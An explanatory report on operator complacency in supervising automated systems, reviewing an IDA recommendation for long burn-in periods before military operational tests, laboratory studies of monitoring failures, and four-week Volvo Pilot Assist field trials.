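# Operator complacency in supervising automated systems, and why operational tests need long burn-in periods to reveal it

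## What is operator complacency, and what is a burn-in period?

Operator complacency means checking an automated system less than its risk of failure warrants. Operators supervise automated systems because the systems sometimes fail, but they tend to check a system less after watching it work well for weeks. Complacent operators miss some failures and catch others late. The problem affects pilots watching an autopilot, drivers of cars that steer themselves, and soldiers at the console of an air-defence system.

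*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) was written for military testers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. Where the plan for using a system includes a human monitor from the start, it recommends a long operational test that aims to understand complacency. An operational test is a trial of a complete system by its intended users under realistic conditions, which officials use to decide whether to field it. At a minimum, the paper recommends that the units taking part first have a long burn-in period, which is a stretch of ordinary use before formal testing, long enough for the operators' habits to settle.

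The minimum, a burn-in before the test, is considerably weaker than the full recommendation of a long test. A long test lets testers watch complacency develop. A burn-in only gives complacency time to develop before the test begins, so testers who record nothing during those weeks can see how complacent the operators have become but miss how it happened. In a footnote, Porter and colleagues add that a system with built-in data recording can also supply data from the burn-in, so that the time is not wasted.

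The IDA paper's reasoning starts from workload. Supervising a reliable system can leave a person with little to do, and people with little to do become bored, disengaged or complacent, so they are not ready when they have to step in. People are also notoriously bad at long watches for rare events, for which the paper cites work by Jerison and Pickett from 1964. In most cases, it says, complacency "does not develop overnight", so a brief trial with newcomers will probably miss it. The whole case for a burn-in rests on this last step, but the paper cites research only for the earlier ones. It also doesn't specify how long a burn-in should be.

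Porter and colleagues want acquisition officials to show "extreme skepticism" when someone proposes, late in a programme, to fix a deficiency in the system by adding a human monitor. They expect the monitor's success to depend heavily on how rarely it must intervene and how little time it has to do so. They also think a programme that needs meaningful human control should have to demonstrate that its way of operating provides it.

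Suppose a system fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and its developers assume that operators will notice 90 per cent of these failures in time to act. The developers would then expect operators to miss one dangerous failure every 10,000 hours. If operators notice only 50 per cent after half a year of service, they will miss one every 2,000 hours, five times as many as expected, even though the machine has not changed.

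### The supervising operator's job

A supervising operator watches an automated system and has to step in when it fails. Porter and colleagues describe this role as one of several ways to divide a task between a person and a machine. With an operator in the loop, the person chooses and performs the actions with the machine's help. With an operator on the loop, the machine could do the task alone, but a person monitors it and may intervene. In an operator-initiated loop, someone gives the order and does not monitor what follows. Some tasks involve no human, and in others the roles are reversed, as when an automatic ground-collision avoidance system monitors the flight and takes over from the pilot.

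In a footnote to this scheme, the IDA paper gives fire-and-forget systems and on-the-loop systems "with inattentive supervisors" as examples of the operator-initiated loop. Complacency can therefore move a system from one category to another without any change to its software, while the system is still officially described as having a human monitor.

Complacency is also easier to detect when the operator must approve each action than when the operator only watches. If a patrol drone proposes each leg of its route and waits for approval, an inattentive operator delays the patrol, and somebody will notice. The approvals also leave a record of how long the operator took to respond and how often the operator refused. If the drone flies without waiting for approval, the operator's silence counts as consent, so an attentive operator and an absent one produce the same record until something goes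 wrong. Requiring approval doesn't prevent complacency, since an operator can approve a proposal without reading it. A single system may combine both arrangements, which is one reason to follow the IDA advice and decide the operator's role task by task.

### Where the term comes from and how researchers define it

The term "complacency" entered the study of automation through aviation incident reports. In the 1970s the US Federal Aviation Administration wanted to collect incident reports, and it asked NASA to run the scheme because NASA had no power to regulate or punish. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976, according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) covers the system's first three months, in which it received 1,464 reports, according to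 the abstract filed under *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, quote the reporting system's definition from Billings and colleagues: self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance" and rests on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Accident investigators were using the word too. A contribution whose title begins "Complacency - It Kills", by John R. McDonald and William D. Barnhart, appears in the International Society of Air Safety Investigators' *Proceedings 1977*.

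A definition of this kind is hard to use because it describes a state of mind, and it also sounds like blame. Nobody can observe self-satisfaction on a flight deck, so investigators tend to infer it from the accident. The explanation is then circular, because the missed fault is both the evidence that the crew were complacent and the thing their complacency is supposed to explain.

Parasuraman and Manzey found no agreed definition of complacency in the literature, but they identified three features that many definitions share: a person is monitoring an automated system, they monitor it less often than some standard or optimal rate, and this shortfall has a directly observable effect on performance. The effect is usually that the operator misses a failure or reacts to it late. Together, these features define complacency as something a tester could measure.

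Complacency has to involve monitoring, so general slackness does not count, nor does a pilot's carelessness while flying by hand. The monitoring also has to fall below a standard. A missed failure is not enough to show that it did, because someone who looks exactly as often as they should will still sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. Judging the monitoring therefore requires a standard for how often the operator should look, and most real systems don't have one. Finally, the poor monitoring has to have an effect. This condition is the most awkward for testers, because if the automation never fails during a test, even operators who have almost stopped looking will not miss a failure.

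Complacency in this sense also differs from trust, which Porter and colleagues define as a belief that one can depend on something in a vulnerable situation. An operator may trust a system completely and still check it every two minutes because the procedure requires it. A questionnaire would measure this operator's trust but not their checking.

Researchers disagree somewhat about which conditions produce complacency. The IDA paper attributes it to having too little to do, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from laboratory studies that it appears when other tasks compete with the automation for the operator's attention. Both explanations may be right for different jobs. But a unit that spends its burn-in watching one screen practises different habits from a unit that uses the system alongside all its other work.

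### Other reasons for missing a failure

Several other things can make a supervisor miss a failure or handle it badly. They develop over different lengths of time, so the design of a test depends on which ones the testers want to detect.

Automation bias is the concept closest to complacency. It means relying on an automated aid's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of looking at the evidence oneself. A radar operator shows it by accepting the label "hostile" without examining the track, or by assuming that all is well because no alarm has sounded. Parasuraman and Manzey regarded automation bias and complacency as overlapping, with attention central to both, and the second example could reasonably be called either. Automation bias concerns what a person does with the aid's advice, whereas complacency concerns how often the person looks at all.

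The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection of rare signals over a single watch. It can affect operators on their first day with a system, and rest between watches largely reverses it. Complacency, if IDA is right about how it develops, carries over from one watch to the next. A four-hour session with new operators might therefore reveal a vigilance decrement without showing how the same people will behave in their fourth month.

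Complacency differs from fatigue, which is a loss of capacity caused by lack of sleep or prolonged work. Fatigue impairs tasks without automation as much as it impairs supervision, and even a well-rested operator can be complacent.

Loss of manual skill matters after the operator has noticed the failure. The operator sees the fault in time and takes control, but steers badly after months of not steering. Like complacency, skill loss grows with long use of a reliable system, so a burn-in period may well produce both. Testers who record only whether the mission succeeded cannot tell which one they have found. They would also need to record when the operator noticed the fault and, separately, how well the operator then performed.

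### Operational and developmental testing

The US military tests a new system in two broad ways. In developmental testing, engineers and government testers compare the system and its parts with the requirements and specifications, and use the results to judge and improve the design. The Department of Defense (DoD) advises on this work in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Operational testing examines the finished system in the hands of the people who will use it. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) defines it as requiring a system representative of production or fielding, "realistic combat conditions" and "typical military users", and adds that the operators must be trained. The two kinds of testing can overlap, because the DoD also tells operational testers to use relevant developmental tests, training and exercises as much as they can.

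The same instruction defines operational effectiveness as the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions. The operators are therefore part of what is being tested, so an operator who no longer looks at the screen is a defect in the unit, much like a faulty sensor.

But "trained" and "typical" leave open how long the operators have used the system. A crew that finished its course last Friday is trained and is typical of the system's first week in service, but it may be quite untypical of the second year. IDA argues that a burn-in makes the test "actually operationally realistic", which is in effect an argument for testing with operators who are typical of longer-term use.

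The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets further rules for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It concentrates on supervised learning (training a model on labelled examples) and for now leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning. Testers must evaluate, among other things, the user's ability to recognise and react to unexpected behaviour by the system, which complacency erodes. If testers measured this ability in the operators' first week, they could meet the requirement and still get a result that no longer held months later.

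Testers who want experienced supervisors for a system that is not yet in service can't borrow them from another unit, because no unit has used it. They have to use a burn-in period to give some operators that experience. The Department of Defense makes a related point in its guidebook for developmental testers: planners find it hard to work out how people and autonomous systems should operate together when there are no existing operators to learn from.

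### Two meanings of "burn-in"

"Burn-in" has a different meaning in hardware engineering, where manufacturers run electronic parts before shipping them so that the defective ones fail in the factory. IEEE's *Burn in*, a reference page from the electrical engineers' professional body, lists integrated circuits, aerospace electronics and implantable medical devices among the uses. The practice is based on the "bathtub curve" described in IEEE's *Infant Mortality*, in which the failure rate starts high and falls, stays flat through the product's useful life, and rises again as parts wear out. IEEE's *Early Life* explains that the rate falls at first because weak units fail and leave the population.

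With operators, burn-in gives people's habits time to settle, and nobody is removed from the group as failed hardware would be. Hardware is more dependable after burn-in, but operators may handle the system more fluently and check it less. A manufacturer uses burn-in to remove early failures from the product, while a tester uses it to exclude early results that look too good because the system is new and operators are still watching it closely.

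Statisticians use the term in a third way, which is closer to the meaning here. In some kinds of simulation they discard the first results as burn-in, because those results still reflect the arbitrary starting point rather than the state the process eventually settles into. For an operator, the settled state is a plateau, the level at which checking stops changing with further experience. The hardware meaning is still useful as a warning that a burn-in can be too long. Extra time pushes the surviving parts towards wear-out, so the engineer has to know how the failure rate changes over time before choosing a duration.

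## How is complacency measured, and how quickly does it appear in the laboratory?

To choose the length of a burn-in, testers need a way to measure complacency and some idea of how quickly it appears. Psychologists have studied both in the laboratory since the early 1980s, mostly with simulated cockpits, radar screens and cars, in sessions of two hours or less. In several experiments, people missed a large share of the automation's failures within their first hour of using it, which is awkward for IDA.

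### Ways to measure complacency

Most experimenters measure complacency by the detection rate, the share of automation failures that operators notice in time to act. This rate means little without a manual baseline, the detection rate of people who watch for the same faults without automation, because some faults are hard to see. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1993 study by May and colleagues in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the monitoring by hand. A tester who compared only the automated conditions might have concluded that lowering reliability had eliminated complacency.

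Measuring detection rates also requires failures, preferably many, because whether an operator catches any single one depends heavily on luck. Merritt and colleagues point out that the circularity that affects accident investigation affects experiments too.

Response time is more sensitive, since operators may notice faults later and later before they start to miss them. But an average over only the failures that operators caught can improve as the worst cases become misses and drop out of it. Response time may also combine the time taken to notice a fault with the time taken to decide what to do.

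A large advantage of eye tracking is that testers can count how often an operator looks at a display while the automation is still working properly. This measure also fits the definition of complacency as too little checking. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, studied air traffic controllers using an automated aid. Merritt and colleagues report that the controllers who missed the aid's errors had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process. Two other teams found much the same.

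However, looking at a gauge is not enough to catch a failure. In 1997 Duley and colleagues tried to eliminate complacency by moving the automated gauges to the centre of the screen, where operators could hardly avoid looking at them, but operators still missed failures. Singh and colleagues tried the same idea that year with no more success. Operators apparently looked at the gauges without taking in what they showed. An eye tracker could therefore record normal checking by an operator whose attention was on something else.

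When the automation gives advice, experimenters can instead count how many pieces of relevant evidence an operator opens before accepting the advice. Bahner and colleagues (2008) compared this count with what a full check would require. Like eye tracking, the method works without automation failures, and it also provides a standard for judging the operator's checking, which most real systems lack. It works only if the operator has to do something visible, such as opening a page, to see each piece of evidence, and it can't show whether the operator read what they opened.

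A cruder method is to ask people afterwards what they noticed. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, used it in the first of two experiments, in which software took over one of three flight tasks for ten minutes at a time and occasionally performed it slightly wrong. Participants later reported 50 per cent of these deviations when the software was steering, 40 per cent when it was monitoring the gauges and 25 per cent when it was managing the fuel. These figures reflect what participants remembered as well as what they noticed. The experimenters did not ask after every block because they did not want to prompt people to look for deviations.

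Questionnaires are inexpensive, but they measure behaviour only indirectly. The established one, which Singh and colleagues published in 1993, has 16 items that mostly concern trust in particular machines, such as whether the respondent feels safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new items, many of them about heavy workloads, and gave them to 475 people online. The answers fell into two scales, one about using automation to reduce one's workload and one about monitoring it. Only the monitoring scale was related to how often people said they would check automation in a set of imagined situations. The correlation was 0.42 in size, so the scale accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in those answers. Those answers are also self-reports, and an operator may sincerely but wrongly believe that they check the gauges often. The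 researchers acknowledge that eye tracking or another record of real monitoring would be stronger evidence.

### The 1993 flight simulation

In the best-known experiment on complacency, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*) tested 40 people in two versions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues gives the details of the main version, which had 24 participants aged 19 to 43.

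Participants had three tasks on one screen. They always did two of them manually, keeping a drifting target centred with a joystick and pumping fuel between tanks to hold two of the tanks at a set level. The third task was to watch four gauges for malfunctions. When a pointer shifted away from the middle of its gauge, a red light normally came on and software corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice the pointer and press the right key.

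Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The automation always caught 14 of them (88 per cent) for some participants and nine (56 per cent, although a later review by Parasuraman and Manzey gives 52) for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed four 30-minute sessions. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

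Participants whose automation had constant reliability detected 33 per cent of its failures, compared with 82 per cent for those whose automation varied in reliability. Both groups had done well, and about equally so, when they monitored the gauges manually during practice. They also steered and managed fuel equally well during the experiment, so the better group had not simply taken attention away from those tasks.

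The effect appeared quickly. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in each of the eleven ten-minute blocks that followed. The gap seems to have widened mainly because the varying-reliability group improved, with its detection rate rising above 80 per cent after the fourth block. The constant-reliability group seems to have performed poorly from very early on rather than declining gradually. Parasuraman and colleagues write that its detection rate "remained at a low level".

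This fits the experimenters' starting idea, which came from the psychologist Ellen Langer. She argued that people can form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that encountering it again in the same way reinforces that view. If complacency begins this way, much of it might be in place after a single uneventful session.

In the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the automation off and changed nothing else, so participants had to catch all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. The constant-reliability group improved but still did not reach the other group's level, which is a little surprising given that malfunctions occurred more than once a minute.

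Surprisingly, it also made no significant difference whether constant automation caught 88 per cent of malfunctions or 56 per cent. If there is really no difference, that would rule out the simple explanation that people detect more failures when they see more of them. But if the groups were equal in size, each condition had only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, and May and colleagues did find one.

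The experiment also illustrates how a combined score can hide complacency. If the automation catches 14 of 16 malfunctions and the operator catches a third of the other two, together they catch about 92 per cent. An operator who caught 82 per cent of the malfunctions the automation missed would raise the total to about 98 per cent. The two operators differ by nearly 50 points, but the team scores differ by only six, and a tester who looked only at the overall result might not think that worth investigating.

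When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the steering and fuel tasks, participants had only to monitor the automation. They detected nearly all the failures, and varying the automation's reliability no longer affected their performance. This result is the main reason to think that complacency depends on competing tasks. It is hard to reconcile with IDA's explanation that complacency starts because the operator has too little to do, since the participants with the least to do in this experiment were the best supervisors.

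Even the more reliable of the two constant-reliability systems failed 12 times an hour, far more often than a system that fails once in 1,000 hours. The other failed 42 times an hour, and few organisations would put such a machine into service. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency could still limit performance at reliabilities between 99 and 100 per cent, but they had not tested systems in that range.

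### One failure in half an hour

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, came somewhat closer to real conditions by having the automation fail only once per 30-minute session. When participants had several tasks, about half caught the failure. Fewer caught it when it came late in the session than when it came early.

The result answers part of the objection about unrealistic failure rates, since people still missed failures when failures were rare, and half an hour was long enough to show it. The decline towards the end of the session could mean that participants had come to rely on the automation after watching it work for 20 minutes, or it could be an ordinary vigilance decrement. A single session can't separate the two, because experience with the system and time since the last break increase together.

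### Experiments with automated cars

Driving experiments have the same difficulty. De Waard, Van der Hulst and colleagues (1999), in *Driver Behavior in an Emergency Situation in the Automated Highway System*, put 20 people in a simulated car that controlled its own speed and could travel in a platoon. When the system failed, the drivers had to take over speed control to avoid ending up 10 centimetres from another vehicle, but half of them did nothing.

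The figure comes from ten people out of 20, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. Drivers rated this ride the riskiest afterwards, so some of the ten may have seen the gap closing and assumed that the car would deal with it. That would be closer to automation bias than to complacency, and a tester who recorded only whether the driver braked couldn't tell the two apart. The drivers reported less mental effort when the car drove itself, and their heart rates also suggested this. These results are consistent with IDA's concern about idle supervisors, but they don't show that low effort caused the missed takeovers.

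Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, measured detection more directly. Their participants sat in a simulator with partial driving automation, in which the car steered and controlled its speed while the driver had to keep watching the road. The car travelled along a straight road in fog, passing cars stopped at junctions. Most had stopped safely, but a few stuck out into the lane. The automation could not detect these hazards, so participants had to press a button when they saw one. By the end of the 40-minute drive they detected 30 per cent fewer hazards than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and they tended to react more slowly.

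The same team then repeated the drive with 60 people, varying how often stopped cars appeared and whether drivers could predict which side of the road they would be on. Detection fell again, with nearly all of the drop between the first ten minutes and the second. Drivers did worse when cars appeared more often or in unpredictable places, and they rated the work as demanding and stressful. The team concluded that watching the automation had overloaded the drivers.

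These drives are good evidence that supervising a car is tiring and that detection can get worse within 20 minutes. They are weaker evidence of complacency, because the experimenters had taken away the participants' phones and watches, told them exactly what to look for and given them nothing else to do. By this report's definitions, most of the decline is probably a vigilance decrement, which a break might have reversed.

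Their results also complicate the idea that operators with a single task are safe. People who only watched gauges did very well in the 1993 experiment, but people who only watched a road got steadily worse. However, a gauge in the flight simulation stayed out of range for up to ten seconds, while each stopped car in the repeat drive was visible for about a third of a second, so a brief lapse of attention was enough to miss it.

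### Experienced controllers and pilots

Evidence suggests that complacency affects trained professionals as well as students in psychology laboratories. Metzger and Parasuraman tested fully qualified air traffic controllers in a simulation of a future system in which pilots would share responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. An automated aid warned the controllers of conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to come too close. When the aid worked reliably, the controllers performed better and found the work easier. When the aid was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than when they worked without it.

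The design is useful because the same aid produced both results. A test with only the reliable version would have shown a clear benefit and no drawback.

Singh and colleagues found complacency in experienced operators in 1998, and Galster and Parasuraman found it in instrument-rated pilots in 2001. Merritt and colleagues cite both studies alongside the work on controllers. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

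Thackray and Touchstone's earlier study, *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists* (1982), is somewhat more encouraging about experts. They asked 16 experienced controllers to watch a simulated radar screen for two hours and press a button whenever an aircraft's displayed altitude went outside set limits. Half of the controllers then corrected the altitude themselves, while the other half waited for a computer to correct it and had to step in only if it failed, which it never did. The second group noticed changes somewhat more slowly on average, as the researchers had expected if complacency set in, but the difference was not statistically significant, and only one person in each group missed anything.

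This was a rather weak test of complacency. The computer took over the correction, but controllers in both groups still had to find every altitude change themselves, so they had little opportunity to stop looking. Thackray and Touchstone recognised that their procedure might not have produced complacency at all. They also suggested that trained controllers might be able to stay attentive even when less involved.

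The second suggestion has some support. The controllers, who had ten years or more of experience, noticed changes faster than a comparison group of 16 people without the training, and 14 of the controllers missed none, compared with eight of the others. Yet both groups slowed down by a similar amount in the last half-hour.

The controllers in these experiments were experts at air traffic control but new to the automation. The experiments therefore show that professional skill does not prevent complacency, but they do not show how months of using one particular system would affect it. A military unit receiving a new system is in much the same position, since its experienced soldiers have never used that system.

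### A study that found almost no effect

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, ran another test, this time with an aid that took over some of the monitoring. For two hours, 40 students watched 16 aircraft on two flight paths. Their hardest job was to spot two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which meant comparing altitudes constantly. Half of the students had the aid, which alerted them to these pairs but failed to do so twice, about 15 minutes into the session and again near the end.

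The students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts that the aid missed. The students without it caught 36 of the same 40. All the misses in both groups came near the end. The researchers had predicted that students with the aid would do worse and that the gap would grow during the session, but neither prediction held.

At the first failure, however, students with the aid took 28.2 seconds on average to notice the conflict, compared with 14.1 seconds for students without it. By the last failure the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant. Slower responses to a first failure are a known pattern. Still, a study usually cited as finding no complacency did find that response time doubled, though only at the first failure.

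The detection rates also depended on how long operators had to respond. A conflict in this experiment stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, whereas a malfunction in the 1993 flight simulation lasted for ten. The average response in both of Thackray and Touchstone's groups took longer than ten seconds, so it would have counted as a miss under the shorter limit. The displays were also too different for a direct comparison, so the detection rates of 87.5 and 33 per cent do not show that one group of operators was nearly three times as attentive as the other.

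Thackray and Touchstone suggested that their instructions might explain the result. They had told the students with the aid that backing it up was an important part of their job, and students who took this seriously might have kept looking. They also cautioned that complacency might not be a significant problem over "relatively short periods of time", and that definitive answers might need lengthy field studies that introduced occasional failures during realistic work. IDA recommended something similar 31 years later.

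Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attributed the absence of complacency to the lack of competing tasks, which seems the better explanation. The short session can't fully explain it, because participants in the 1993 experiment were missing most failures within 20 minutes. The instructions probably helped, but the 1993 participants had also been told to catch what the automation missed. Unlike the others, they also had to operate a joystick and pump fuel.

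The radar students also had to watch for faults, which were signaled by three Xs in place of an aircraft's altitude. But the Xs appeared exactly where the students had to look for conflicts, so they could search for both at once. In the flight simulation, by contrast, participants could not watch the gauges while using the joystick.

### What a fast effect means for IDA's argument

Porter and colleagues wrote that complacency in most cases "does not develop overnight". The 1993 experiment is a fairly direct counterexample, since poor monitoring appeared in well under an hour. If complacency always appeared this fast, a unit would not need months of burn-in before a test could detect it. An afternoon of testing with competing tasks, a manual baseline and enough failures might be enough.

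One reason not to go that far is that the fast effect may not be the one IDA had in mind. The participants in 1993 were busy, and the experimenters had told them to concentrate on other tasks, so they neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions. IDA's typical supervisor is bored, with one reliable system to watch and little else to do. The closest laboratory equivalent is the version in which monitoring was the only task, and participants in that version caught nearly everything. Boredom may well take weeks to produce complacency, and these experiments, which lasted two hours or less, were too short to test this.

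The other reason is that the early appearance of complacency doesn't show how it will develop. Operators who detect a third of failures in their first hour might improve as they learn how the system fails, or they might get worse over months without an incident. IDA's argument depends on their getting worse, or at least on new operators being a poor guide to experienced ones. A large difference in either direction between performance on the first day and the level at which it settles would justify a burn-in, even if some complacency was there from the start.

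## How does monitoring change over repeated sessions, weeks and months?

People seem to monitor the same reliable system worse with each session. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had participants fly a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several cockpit displays for failures. At realistic levels of reliability, participants monitored very poorly, and they got worse as they gained experience. In the second of the two experiments, they had a single automation failure to detect over three sessions, according to the dissertation behind the paper, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004).

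A vigilance decrement could explain the late misses in Molloy and Parasuraman's single half-hour session, but it poorly explains monitoring that gets worse from one session to the next. Participants probably carried over something they had learned about the system.

Participants also did worse on the more demanding displays, and their performance on these continued to fall as they gained experience. This is a little surprising, because people usually get better at a difficult task with practice. Bailey also found that participants who reported trusting automation more, having more confidence in it and using it more often were poorer monitors overall. Trust also rose with the system's reliability, so the result doesn't establish that trust itself caused the poor monitoring.

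Three laboratory sessions suggest that monitoring gets worse with experience, but they cover far less time than half a year at a console and don't show how far monitoring declines or when it levels off.

### Four weeks with Volvo's Pilot Assist

Most of the evidence on longer use comes from cars, because the public can buy cars that need constant supervision and researchers can put cameras in them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US motor insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to lend Volvo S90 saloons to volunteers around Boston for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a partial driving automation system that drivers were supposed to use with their hands on the wheel. After about 90 minutes of training, the volunteers drove the Volvo as they would their own car and turned on the automation when they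 liked.

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) analysed ten of these drivers. The longer they used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel, compared with driving manually. When they used only adaptive cruise control, which controls speed and following distance but not steering, they were no more disengaged than in manual driving, and sometimes less.

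IIHS first announced that drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist had become more than twice as likely to be disengaged by the end of the month. It then found errors in how analysts had coded the Volvo video, had all of it recoded, and dropped the data from a second car that had not gone through the same checks. A correction now at the top of IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) raises the figure to more than three times and reports that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as at the beginning of the study.

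The figure of 17 is probably a comparison with manual driving instead. In a later analysis of the same group, the odds of driving with both hands off the wheel in the last two weeks were 17.4 times as high with Pilot Assist as without it, and 9.6 times as high as with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks. The 9.6-fold increase is still large, but considerably smaller than the one in the correction.

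In that later analysis, *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) extended the trial to 29 drivers. Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the trial without a request from the researchers, so the team split the drivers into three groups. Ten drivers took part before both updates (group A), ten between them (group B), and nine after both (group C).

Analysts checked the video for visual-manual distraction, meaning activities that need the eyes and hands, such as using a phone, adjusting the dashboard screen, eating or grooming. They counted only driving above 25 miles per hour on motorways and similar roads. The table gives the share of driving time each group spent distracted, and the hours of Pilot Assist driving on which each figure is based.

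| Group | Weeks | Distracted, driving manually | Distracted, using Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A | 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B | 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B | 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C | 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C | 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B followed the pattern expected from IDA's argument. Drivers were distracted less often with Pilot Assist than without it in the first two weeks, but more often with it in the last two weeks. A tester who stopped after the first two weeks might have concluded that automation made people more careful.

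Group C does not fit this pattern. From the start, its drivers were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist, roughly twice as much as when they drove manually. A two-week test of group C would have revealed the problem, and another two weeks would have added almost no information.

### How reliable are the Volvo results?

The most obvious weakness is the small amount of driving. Group B's figure of 24.7 per cent comes from 0.6 hours, or about 36 minutes, shared among ten people. Eating, grooming and similar activities made up nearly all of that percentage, or between eight and nine minutes. These episodes lasted 22 seconds on average but varied greatly, so a few long ones may account for much of the total, and a single driver's meal could have noticeably changed the figure.

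The statistical uncertainty is correspondingly large. In group A, the odds of distraction with Pilot Assist were 3.3 times as high in the last two weeks as in the first two, but the 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) ran from 0.96 to 11.2. That range just includes 1, which would mean no change. In group B the odds were 4.4 times as high, with an interval from 1.2 to 15.8. Group A's handling of phones rose an estimated 6.6 times, but the interval ran from 0.04 to 1,065, which is so wide that the size of the change, and even its direction, are practically unknown.

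Some of group A's changes are clearer. The odds of eating, grooming and similar activities with Pilot Assist rose by a factor of 4.6, and the lower end of the confidence interval was above two. The increase in driving with both hands off the wheel was also statistically significant. However, Reagan and colleagues made about 90 such comparisons across the three groups, and four or five would be expected to look significant by chance even if nothing had changed.

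Groups A and B also changed their behaviour in different ways. Group A drivers took their hands off the wheel for 6.2 per cent of their Pilot Assist time in the last two weeks, up from 0.5 per cent. Group B drivers almost never did. Their use of phones and dashboard controls with Pilot Assist fell from 6.7 to 1.3 per cent, while eating and grooming rose from 1.1 to 24 per cent. Either the drivers became complacent in different ways or some of these changes are noise. Either way, a tester who tracked only phones would have reached opposite conclusions about the two groups.

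Drivers could also stop using Pilot Assist, and many apparently used it less. Across the three groups, use fell from 22 hours in the first two weeks to about 9.5 in the last two. Reagan and colleagues think some drivers tried the system cautiously and then gave up on it, which could raise the average level of distraction. Suppose half the drivers are distracted for 5 per cent of their time with the automation and the other half for 20 per cent. If they all use it equally, the average is 12.5 per cent. If the cautious half stop using it, the average rises to 20 per cent, although no driver has become more distracted. Soldiers usually can't opt out of the system their unit has to operate, so a military tester would learn very little from a change of this kind.

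Comparing Pilot Assist with manual driving has a similar problem, because drivers chose when to switch it on. Volvo's manual recommends it for long motorway trips in steady traffic, where drivers may have felt free to do other things, such as eating, even without it.

Manual driving still helps check whether drivers were simply getting used to the borrowed car and its cameras. In group A, distraction rose by 4.7 percentage points in manual driving and by 13.1 points with Pilot Assist. In group B, it fell by 3.2 points in manual driving and rose by 17.3 points with Pilot Assist. Familiarity with the car therefore explains at most part of the increase with Pilot Assist in these two groups. In group C, distraction rose slightly more in manual driving than with Pilot Assist.

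### Why was group C different?

Group C differed from groups A and B in recruitment, training and software. For groups A and B, the researchers recruited people who commuted five days a week with at least half an hour of motorway driving each way. For group C, they required at least 100 miles of motorway driving a week. Training for groups A and B stressed the automation's limits and the conditions in which it worked, whereas group C's training stressed the automation's benefits. A researcher also demonstrated the system to each group C participant before they drove, and group C had newer software.

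The software updates are probably not the main explanation. Group B's drivers were still cautious in their first two weeks, even though they had the first update. That update kept Pilot Assist steering in places where it had previously dropped out, such as tunnels, curves and exits without lane markings, which might have led drivers to watch it less. The second update made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent, which should have discouraged inattention if it had any effect. It may well have shortened group C's periods with both hands off the wheel, which averaged about four seconds, compared with 11 seconds for group A in its last two weeks.

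Another possible explanation is that group C's drivers gained experience faster. The nine of them averaged two hours each with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, while drivers in groups A and B averaged 16 and 18 minutes each over the whole month. At its average rate, group C passed those totals in two or three days. If habits depend on hours of use, group C could have gone through the same change in its first week, and an average over two weeks would have hidden it.

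This explanation fits all three groups, but the trial can't confirm it. Group C's drivers may just have been readier to do other things at the wheel. They held a phone for 9 per cent of their driving time, compared with 1.9 per cent in group A and 0.8 per cent in group B. An hour-by-hour record of each driver's distraction could help to separate the two explanations, since a driver who was distracted from the first few minutes had not had time to become complacent through use.

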